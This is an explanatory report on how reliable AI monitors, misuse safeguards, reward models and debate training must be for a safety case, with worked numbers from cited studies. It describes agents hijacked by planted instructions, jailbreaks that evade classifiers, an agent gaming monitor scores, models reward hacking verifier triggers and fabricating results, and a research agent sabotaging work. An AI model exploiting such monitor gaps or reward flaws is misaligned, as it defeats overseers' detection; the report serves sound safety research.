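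AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would be impractical for any company. Gao tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which planted instructions are meant to hijack an agent. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out such an instruction. The sample is small, but it shows that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good recall at the threshold a company will use.

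For monitors that companies have built, catching more harmful actions also means many more false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Iris Cyber Probe, a probe, or small classifier, that reads a language model's internal activity as it works. At a strict threshold, it caught 67.6% of harmful requests in one test and wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. At a looser threshold, it caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 5.7%. If those rates carried over to the invented deployment, moving to the looser threshold would add about 34,000 false alarms for each additional harmful action caught.

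The false alarm rates from that test might not apply to other work, because its harmless requests were about cybersecurity and so resembled attacks. At the looser threshold, the probe flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. A developer therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on the kind of work its own system will do.

One of the two main ways to choose a threshold is to weight each kind of error by how bad it is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) treats an extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as an extra percentage point of misses. A single miss still counts for far more than a single false alarm, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. In the invented deployment, a percentage point of false alarms is 100,000 tasks and a percentage point of misses is one harmful action,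 so one missed action would count as much as 10,000 false alarms. If a false alarm cost $10 to deal with, a missed action would count as a loss of $100,000, and a serious harm as a loss of $10 million.

The other way to set the threshold is to fix one error rate and minimise the other. Gao fixes the false alarm rate and maximises detection, as do Pramod and colleagues. This suits a developer whose review staff can't grow, but the resulting recall may be too low for its risk target. For a safety case, the developer must first derive the recall it needs and then find the threshold that achieves it with the fewest false alarms. If that is still more false alarms than it can review, it needs a better monitor, a lower harmful-action rate or a smaller deployment.

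A threshold can also produce more false alarms on new cases than intended. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds set to produce false alarms in 10% of cases produced them in 19% to 20% of new cases. The invented company would have to hire extra reviewers, or its staff could face about twice as many flags as planned.

### Combining a cheap and a costly monitor

Better monitors are usually larger models, and running one on every task is expensive. Anthropic found in 2025 that using its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter traffic to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to Sonnet's running cost. A probe needs much less extra computation because it reuses calculations the monitored model has already done. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on a separate processor, the monitored model's output slowed by 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users.

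In a cascade, the cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to the costly one. The costly monitor checks those cases again before anyone blocks them, so the cheap monitor can have a low threshold and a high false alarm rate.

The invented monitor from the threshold table could be the first stage of a cascade. It can be set to pass on 99.67% of harmful tasks and about 9.9% of harmless ones. Suppose the second monitor catches 99.5% of the harmful tasks it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade then has a recall of 0.9967 × 0.995, or about 99.2%, and raises 9,900 false alarms a year, compared with 990,000 from the first monitor alone. If the first monitor costs a hundredth as much per task as the second, the cascade costs about 11% as much as running the second monitor on every task. The same money spent on the second monitor alone would pay for checking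 about 11% of tasks, and if the company chose them at random, recall could not exceed 11%.

Recall of 99.2% is slightly below the 99.67% that equal shares require. The company could close the gap by raising coverage and response to about 99.9% each, or by passing more tasks to the second stage. This type of cascade can't have higher recall than its first stage, because the costly monitor checks only the tasks that the cheap one passes on. The 99.5% must also hold for those tasks, which may differ from the ones used to test the costly monitor.

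*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every exchange and passes some to a larger classifier. The final score combines the scores from both, because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The cascade needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design that ran a classifier on every exchange.

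A cascade can outperform the language model it contains. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Requests below the lower threshold pass, requests above the upper one are flagged, and the language model decides only the cases in between. The language model handled fewer than 10% of requests, yet the cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, apparently because the probe was right about some clear cases that the language model got wrong. The error margins were wide, however. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found a smaller but still useful advantage. Adding probes to strong language-model monitors typically gave the same performance at a half to a third of the cost.

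The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, shows how to combine two monitors' scores to get the highest recall at a given false alarm rate. For each pair of scores, the developer divides how often harmful tasks receive that pair by how often harmless tasks do, then flags the tasks with the highest ratios. But the developer has to estimate these ratios from past cases, and an agent that works out how the monitors score it could make the estimates wrong by changing its behaviour.

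Accepting lower recall can also free computing power to monitor more activity. OpenAI's new monitoring starts with small classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every step and send anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company says this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. It has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders can't work out its coverage. An overhead that large gives a company a strong incentive not to monitor work it believes is safe, but OpenAI was wrong about the safety of the model that broke into Hugging Face.

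### Misuse and the effort that safeguards impose

The calculation so far treats harmful actions as events that occur at some rate, but people who misuse a model can try again after being blocked. They can rephrase the request, open a new account or buy a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). A classifier with 99% recall might therefore only delay a determined person. Whether the delay is enough depends on how long that person will keep trying.

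*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases its requirement on this effort. Its hypothetical developer runs an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Novices here are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

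To measure the effort, the developer hires a red team to attack the safeguards and get answers to a set of harmful requests. Each tester's results form a curve that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to what the assistant would provide without safeguards, because a jailbreak can make a model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

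Account bans would constantly interrupt the testers, so the developer measures them separately. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a second red team's estimate of the time it takes to get a new one.

An uplift model then converts the effort into risk. Uplift is the harm the assistant adds to what would happen without it, and the model has three steps:

1. Estimate the risk without the assistant. Experts estimate how many people a year attempt the harm (*a*), the damage if one succeeds (*D*), how long people keep trying, and the chance of success after time *t*, written *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*). The risk is *a* × *D* × the average of *p*ₙₒₙₑ over the times people are willing to spend.
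2. Estimate the chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards, *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*), and then shift it to account for the time spent on evasion. If a misuser can put *Q* requests a unit of time to an unguarded assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q*. With safeguards they also take an evasion time *E*(*r*), which comes from the red team. The new curve satisfies *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*), meaning that the misuser makes the same progress but needs longer.
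3. Calculate the risk with the new curve and subtract the risk from the first step. The difference is the uplift.

In the published equation for the first step, *p*ₚᵣₑ appears where the definitions call for *p*ₙₒₙₑ.

An example with invented numbers shows the steps at work. Ten people a year attempt the harm, and evading the safeguards triples the time that everything takes:

| Time the person will spend | Share of people | Success without the assistant | Success with no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
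|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 9 months | 5% | 1% | 20% | 5% |

Nine months with safeguards yield as much progress as three months without them, so from the second row down, each entry in the last column matches the entry one row up in the column before it. One month with safeguards yields ten days' progress, which is too little to succeed.

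Without the assistant, somebody would succeed about once in 133 years. An unguarded assistant would raise this to once in 3.4 years, and the safeguards would bring it down to once in 20 years. The remaining uplift is 0.0425 successes a year, or one extra success every 24 years.

If the developer accepts at most one additional success per century, tripling the time the work takes isn't enough. But if evading the safeguards made the work take nine times as long, nine months with the assistant would give only the 1% chance of success that one month gave without the delay. People would do just as well without the assistant, so the uplift would be zero. The safeguards must therefore multiply the time by somewhere between three and nine. Safeguards that can be broken are still sufficient if breaking them takes more time than the assistant saves.

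Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. One is that the number of attempts is fixed. If a capable assistant tempted more people to try, the model would understate the risk unless the developer chose a higher number from the start. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Most of the inputs are expert judgements, so the result is very uncertain. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model, but consider an uncertain model generally more useful than none.

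The effort needed to evade the safeguards must also stay high over time. If one person finds a universal jailbreak, which works for almost any request, and shares it, everyone else can evade the safeguards in almost no time. The developer in the example therefore keeps the red team working after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. In a simulation with example numbers, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because people still needed time to complete an attempt, so a one-month response would be fast enough in that case.

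Some published tests already measure effort. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Cunningham and colleagues' cascade. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. That is less than a working week, while Clymer and colleagues count people as making an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on it. Whether a 30-hour delay is enough would depend on how many useful answers the weakness yields before the developer closes it.

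Tests on recorded attacks provide weaker evidence about how much effort an attacker would need to evade a monitor. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had been tried on their model without the probe, the share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never received feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how long it would take to learn to evade it.

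The effort approach works best for harms that take weeks and many requests. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, or that happen faster than a developer can respond. If a single answer could enable the harm, a misuser would need to evade the classifier only once, so the developer would again need very high recall on each request.

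## How accurate must a reward model be?

An error that is rare when a reward model is tested can become common in the system trained with it, because training steers the system towards high-scoring outputs, including those that the reward model overrates. By contrast, a monitor that misses 1% of harmful actions in a representative test should miss about 1% of them in use.

Reward over-optimisation typically shows up as a score that keeps rising while the quality people wanted levels off or falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022 with a set-up still used in, for example, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025). A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement, a smaller reward model learns to imitate it, and a language model trains on the smaller one's scores. The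 gold model's scores then show how much of the improvement is real. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) recall in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that quality under a true reward grew with the square root of the distance the system had moved from its starting point. Under an imperfect reward, quality could fall again as the system moved further.

### Choosing the best of many outputs

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-*n* selection. The system produces *n* outputs for the same task and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Developers use this while a system is running and to choose examples for further training, as Meta did for Llama 2.

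Suppose that a fraction *q* of the system's outputs are flawed but get the top score. One output avoids the flaw with probability 1 − *q*, and all *n* avoid it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If even one has the flaw, the reward model picks it, so the chosen output is flawed with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Outputs to choose from (*n*) | Chance of a flawed choice if *q* is 0.1% | Largest *q* that keeps this chance under 1% |
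|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 1 in a million |

If *q* is 0.1%, the reward model could be right about 99.9% of ordinary outputs and still make a flawed choice most of the time when *n* is 1,000. A test on 1,000 ordinary outputs would have a 37% chance of containing no example of the flaw.

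When *q* is small, the highest acceptable *q* is roughly the acceptable rate of flawed choices divided by *n*. In the invented deployment, the agent attempts a harmful action in one of every 100,000 tasks. If the company had it draft 16 solutions to each task and let a reward model choose, fewer than 1 in 1.6 million drafts could be both harmful and top-scoring if the company wanted to stay at that rate.

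The formula assumes that flawed outputs score higher than every sound one. Under a pass-or-fail check, sound outputs can tie with flawed ones. If a fraction *g* of outputs are sound and pass, and the system breaks ties at random, a chosen output that passed is flawed with probability *q* ÷ (*q* + *g*), however large *n* is. With *q* at 0.1%, this probability is about 0.5% on a task where *g* is 20%, but 50% on a hard task where *g* is only 0.1%. Wrongly accepting a small fraction of outputs therefore raises this probability most on tasks where the system rarely produces sound ones.

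Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a small example in which the reward model is nearly right about the common outputs and overrates two rare ones:

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Without selection, the average true value is 0.31. Choosing the best of 8 raises it to 0.68, mainly because output c becomes common. Choosing the best of 100 lowers it to 0.29, which is worse than no selection. At 1,000, almost every choice is output e, which has a true value of 0.10. A developer who tried only small values of *n* would conclude that the reward model worked well. Wahi's second version puts the largest error on the most common output instead. Selection then makes the results worse even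 at small values of *n*, so the error is much easier to notice.

### How far reinforcement learning can shift the outputs

Reinforcement learning makes outputs with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. KL divergence measures how far this training has moved the system from its starting point. It is the natural logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its starting probability, averaged over the trained system's outputs, and is measured in nats. Developers often penalize KL divergence during training to keep the system's outputs similar to those the reward model learned from.

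How much movement does it take for a flaw to dominate? Suppose a type of output has starting probability *p*. The smallest change that makes it certain is to drop all other outputs and scale up those of this type in proportion. Each is then 1/*p* times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is

ln(1/*p*).

At 10 nats, this covers any type of output with a starting probability above about 1 in 22,000, because *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000. A type that starts at one in a million needs 13.8 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for a stricter measure of distance. Once the limit reaches ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the starting probability of the top-scoring outputs, the policy that scores highest under the reward model produces only those outputs.

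A safety case usually has to rule out much smaller changes. Raising a type of output from probability *p* to probability *r* takes at least

*r* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))

nats. Going from one in a million to 1% takes only 0.08 nats. In the invented deployment, a tenfold rise in the harmful-action rate, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, would take 0.00014 nats. A KL limit of several nats keeps a system's outputs broadly recognisable, but it can't keep rare harmful actions rare.

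These figures describe what a KL limit permits, but training may never find the flaw. A run that samples 256 outputs per step would at first produce a 1-in-22,000 output about once in 86 steps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that wrong rewards for very improbable outputs hardly change the result even if training takes every possible output into account, because each output's effect on the system is proportional to its current probability. The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt and exact updates, and the probability below which an error is harmless shrinks exponentially with training time.

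There is also a general bound on how much the reward model's average error can change. Define the error on an output as its score minus its true value, and suppose all errors lie in a range of width *M*. Wahi derives that training or selection can change the average error by at most

*M*√(KL/2).

A shift from one distribution to another changes the average error by at most *M*, the error's full range, times the share of probability that has moved. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that share to √(KL/2), which reaches 1 at 2 nats. Beyond that point the bound is uninformative, because the share can never exceed 1 and so the average error can never change by more than *M*.

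Two nats is a small divergence. For best-of-*n* selection, the KL divergence is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and this bound passes 2 nats at *n* = 20. To guarantee that the average error changes by at most 1% of *M*, a developer would have to keep the system within 0.0002 nats of its starting point. The sharper Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces √(KL/2) with √(1 − *e*^(−KL)), which stays below 1, but at 2 nats it still allows the average error to change by 93% of *M*.

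The distance also doesn't show whether a system has moved towards an error or away from it. In Wahi's example, the reward model overrates one of three equally likely outputs by one point. Moving 0.28 nats away from that output reduces the average error, while moving only 0.013 nats towards it raises the average error from 0.33 to 0.40.

### Extreme scores, regret and reward shift

The bound above requires a finite *M*, but some reward models have no highest possible score. Their scores may be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose one output in a billion scores a million and all others score about zero. Raising that output's probability to 1 in 1,000 requires a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats, and it lifts the average score from 0.001 to 1,000. With a truly heavy-tailed reward, there are always rarer outputs with more extreme scores, so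 the average score can be made arbitrarily high under any KL limit, however small. If the extreme scores are errors, the average can rise this way without the outputs getting any better.

Zhang and colleagues propose limiting Rényi divergence instead, which penalises large increases in the probability of individual outputs more heavily. They assume that the chance of a score more than *t* from the average falls at least as fast as exp(−(*t*/*K*)^θ), where *K* and θ are positive constants. The average score can then rise only by a limited amount. For best-of-*n*, this limit grows like (ln *n*)^(1/θ). If θ is 0.5, going from 10 samples to 1,000 makes this term nine times as large.

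That result limits how far the score can inflate but doesn't guarantee true quality. Zhang and colleagues report that they had to amplify the scores artificially in one set of experiments, because common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. A developer can avoid infinite scores more simply by capping them, but a cap doesn't help when a rare flaw gets the highest permitted score, as in the derivations above.

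Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-*n*, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best achievable. Let *e* be the reward model's largest error on any possible output and *R* the highest possible reward. Let *C*₁ be 1 divided by the starting probability of the outputs that score highest, and *C*₂ the same for the outputs that are truly best. Then

regret ≤ *e*(√*C*₁ + √*C*₂) + 2*R*√(½ ln(1 + (*C*₁ − 1)/*n*)).

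More samples shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged. If *R* is 1 and both kinds of output start at 1%, the first term is 20*e*. To keep it below 0.1, the reward model would have to be within 0.005 of the truth on every possible output. If it gives the maximum reward to a single worthless answer, *e* is 1 and the bound is useless. The result also assumes that true and estimated rewards both lie between 0 and *R*, and that at least one output gets the maximum score.

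Softening the selection can help, by having the system pick at random but favour higher scores instead of always taking the top one. Aminian and colleagues tested this with a one-billion-parameter language model on prompts that probe for unsafe answers, and used another language model to judge true quality. With the weaker of two reward models, quality fell when *n* was large, and softer selection reduced the fall.

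*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between the result a developer measures and the true result in training with human feedback. It splits the gap into the sum of a sampling error, a reward shift error and a KL clipping error.

- **Sampling error** comes from measuring the system on a limited number of prompts and outputs. It shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts.
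- **Reward shift error** arises because the reward model learned from one distribution of outputs and now scores another. It is at most *C* × *L*, where *L* is the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution. *C* is the root-mean-square ratio, over that same distribution, of an output's new probability to its old one.
- **KL clipping error** arises because developers cap extreme probability ratios to keep training stable, so the penalty no longer measures the true KL divergence. It is at most the strength of the penalty times the average amount cut off.

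Collecting more evaluation data reduces only the first of these. Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, a finite *C* and *L*, and a finite average for the uncapped log ratios. The trained system must also never produce an output that had zero probability when the developer collected the reward model's data.

Because of the reward shift term, a reward model can do well in testing and still be badly wrong after training. A reward model that is off by the full scale on 1 output in 22,000 and perfect on the rest has a root-mean-square error of 0.67%, which would look excellent. If training makes the system always produce that type of output, *C* is about 148, and the bound on the average error is 148 × 0.0067, or about 1. The average error reaches that bound, since the reward model is now off by the full scale on every output. A developer can reduce *C* by collecting human comparisons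 on outputs closer to those of the trained system. But comparisons of pairs of outputs don't usually reveal *L* directly, so it is hard to put a reliable number into this bound.

### Test scores and the quality of the trained system

Most benchmarks for reward models measure ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the better output highest. Several groups have trained systems with different reward models to test whether this accuracy predicts the quality of the trained system, and the answer depends heavily on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, using 17 reward models to train copies of the same eight-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy on the benchmark M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the quality of the trained systems,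 while accuracy on another benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%.

A reward model can also choose the right answer for bad reasons. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose an answer. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, plain accuracy had a correlation of only 0.366 with the quality of the trained systems, while a stricter score that also checks the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947. However, the plain accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, so differences in accuracy could predict little.

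A reward model's usefulness also depends on how well it matches the system it trains. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a system built from a different starting model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from the system. Benchmark accuracy is measured on the reward model alone, so it can't capture either mismatch.

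*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores largely by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept answer length much more stable. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, but the difference on programming was less than 1%. Longer answers may raise scores less in programming, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

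Very low accuracy seems to disqualify a reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic rewards and reports an experiment with AI judges of varying accuracy. Training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the system worse, while training with judges right at least 92% of the time improved it. Above that level, extra accuracy may help little. Replacing a rule-based answer checker with xVerify, which was far more accurate, improved the trained system by only 0.8 percentage points.

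Shang and colleagues explain part of this by noting that ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally. If an output's score is wrong but still below average, training does not make that output more likely, so the mistake usually does no harm unless the output was among the best. Some mistakes help, because a system can settle on mediocre outputs that it already produces often, and scoring those outputs too low pushes it towards better ones. Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that weight mistakes by their expected harm in training. These usually predicted the quality of the trained system better than the plain version, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

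### Random errors

Much of the evidence on reward errors comes from tasks with checkable answers. In these tasks, a verifier, such as an answer checker or a set of software tests, replaces the learned reward model, and experimenters can add errors of a known kind.

In the simplest case, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*, regardless of what the answer looks like. Right answers then earn a reward with probability 1 − *b* and wrong ones with probability *a*. The difference between them is

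*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

A common form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Only the differences in reward matter, so random errors scale the signal by *J*, which is one minus the sum of the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, *J* is 0.6. The signal is weaker but still favors right answers, and over many steps it adds up while the errors largely cancel out. If *J* is 0, the rewards don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and if it is negative, training makes wrong answers more likely.

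*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this prediction by training a small model on about 10,000 programming problems, with five runs per setting. The predicted pattern held, but the model solved fewer problems when the rewards contained errors. Gupta and Joshi report that it solved 20.8% of problems with perfect rewards. At *J* = 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances. So *J* alone doesn't determine the result, and wrong acceptances do more damage than wrong rejections.

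Moderately noisy rewards can still train good systems. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. In their main experiment, the verifier sometimes reversed its verdicts on a whole group of answers. If this happens with probability *p*, the average update shrinks to 1 − 2*p* of its normal size, or 60% at *p* = 20%. At the tested rates up to 20%, the trained model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with perfect rewards, and at 30% it stayed within about 2 points. The data at 20% are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

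Errors on individual answers lowered performance more than reversals of whole groups. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of answers independently lowered the best score to 0.864, from 0.900 with perfect rewards. Reversing the results of individual software tests lowered it to 0.854. Both scores are still far above the untrained model's 0.487, though each figure comes from only two runs.

Other experiments suggest that tolerance for reward errors varies greatly between models. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. One Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under perfect rewards, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending partly on how they set up the training.

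The evidence also relies heavily on Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a system, 44 used one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark even when its rewards were completely random, and researchers still disagree about why. It may have seen the benchmark before. When shown 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them, while a Llama model did so for fewer than 4%. A high score after training with noisy rewards may therefore partly reflect what the model already knew.

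### Errors that training can exploit

An error is systematic if it depends on features of the answer, such as its wording or format. Training can then teach a model to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave two language models arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. This let them compare random and systematic errors directly.

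Random errors at moderate rates mainly delayed learning. A verifier that wrongly rejected correct answers in a common format also mainly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format. Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. When the verifier accepted anything that was nearly right, it accepted almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

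The two words led to different results because the models learned different habits along with them. Models that learned to start with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the arithmetic correctly, while models that learned to use "python" wrote code, never ran it, and made up the result. The verifier rewarded this every time, so the "python" models unlearned how to do the arithmetic.

The extra reward a trigger brought, multiplied by how often the untrained model produced it, predicted the damage. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it brought too little extra reward. The initial error rate didn't predict the damage. The trigger "Python" caused a collapse although it was rare at first. In another comparison, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only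 a plateau, even though it made strictly more errors.

Experimenters planted those errors, but real verifiers have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi describe AI judges that approve an answer consisting of a single colon. When Zhao and colleagues trained a system with one such judge, 94% of its outputs eventually contained only the words "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues trained a system on mathematics with a judge that gave pass-or-fail verdicts, and 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. These failures are obvious to anyone who reads the outputs. If a reward model overrated well-hidden sabotage, reading the outputs would not reveal the error, and a monitor might miss the sabotage too.

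Many systematic errors never become a problem, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the errors already present in a set of software tests, without adding any. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points, left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and did not grow over 800 steps. The model received some rewards in error but apparently found no general way to get more of them.

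### What a developer can require

A performance standard such as "95% accurate" would not distinguish a reward model with 5% random errors from one with a single exploitable flaw. Random errors of 5% would probably do little harm, but a flaw that affects 1 output in 1,000 could come to dominate the system's behavior. The standard should therefore set a minimum *J* for random errors and require a search for exploitable ones. For selection, the limit on flawed outputs can be set directly from *n*.

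Developers also need to measure both error rates on the system's own outputs at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend, because a verifier can get worse as the system gets better. In one study they cite, the share of wrong answers a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. Even with these measurements, none of the bounds above can establish a harmful-action rate as low as the invented deployment's 1 in 100,000. A developer has to measure that rate on the trained system and then decide how many harmful actions the deployment can tolerate.

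Retraining the reward model during training can keep it more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues did this without new human judgements, by giving more weight to old comparisons that resembled the system's current outputs. In a summarisation task, the gold model rated 73.6% of the resulting summaries above a reference, compared with 62.9% under standard training. Their method also measured KL divergence from the most recent version of the system instead of the original, and a separate test suggests that this change accounts for about two thirds of such a gain.

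Developers can also use a more reliable check for some of the training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, with a perfect verifier at every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse took a perfect verifier at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger. If the reliable check is a human expert, most developers could not review half of all training steps this way.

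Repairing known flaws takes less effort but is less certain to work. Li and colleagues searched for short phrases that fooled their judge and retrained it to reject them. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that wrong acceptances had caused across two sets of problems. A fresh search then found new phrases that fooled the repaired judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

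## How many errors can a deployed system make before harm follows?

Almost any AI system will still make some errors after training. These errors are tolerable if it takes many of them to cause harm and the developer can correct the system before it has made that many. Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), built their 2025 safety case sketch on this idea. The sketch is the fullest attempt so far to argue from accuracy in training to the safety of a whole system, though they don't think anyone can use it to make a strong case yet.

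The sketch's research agent, which might sabotage the company's work with false results, runs inside an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, and it works for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, in place of one or two weeks of human work. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

### Training by debate

People may be unable to tell whether such a paper is right, so they can't simply reward the good ones. In debate training, two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the winner. The debaters narrow the dispute until the judge can settle what is left. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a dispute over a large piece of code comes down to which version of a software library the company is running. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of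 the code.

A debater can cheat with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one range must contain a factor. But to find out which, the opponent would have to factor the number, which may be practically impossible.

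The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, a version of debate that makes the opponent's job easier. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to assign each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover earns reward by showing where a probability is wrong, so it gains little from an argument whose flaw neither system can locate.

### From accuracy in training to safety in use

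The sketch's four claims involve two error rates. Training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy. Near that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Continued training keeps the agent's error rate during deployment below a slightly higher limit, ε, and at that rate the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

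Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved a form of the claim about ε′. In the July 2026 version of their paper, which corrects an error in an earlier one, they show that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*x* of questions correctly at equilibrium, where *x* is a tolerance that also determines how strict the theorem's conditions are. For an ε′ of 1%, *x* has to be 0.2%.

The main conditions are that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims barely affect the conclusion. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction

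*x* ÷ *S*^(*d* + 1)

of questions. *d* is the number of levels in the debate, and *S* measures how sensitive the argument is. If each subclaim has at most a probability *p* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *S* × *p*. In the paper's example, a majority verdict among studies has an *S* of 4 when two thirds of the studies agree. With that *S* and three levels, each condition could fail on at most 1 question in 128,000. The guarantee of 99% accuracy therefore needs assumptions that hold far more than 99% of the time. It also treats the judge's answers as correct, so systematic mistakes in human judgement come on top of the 1%.

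To keep the error rate below ε, the company scores every action with a debate and retrains the agent after every *k* actions.

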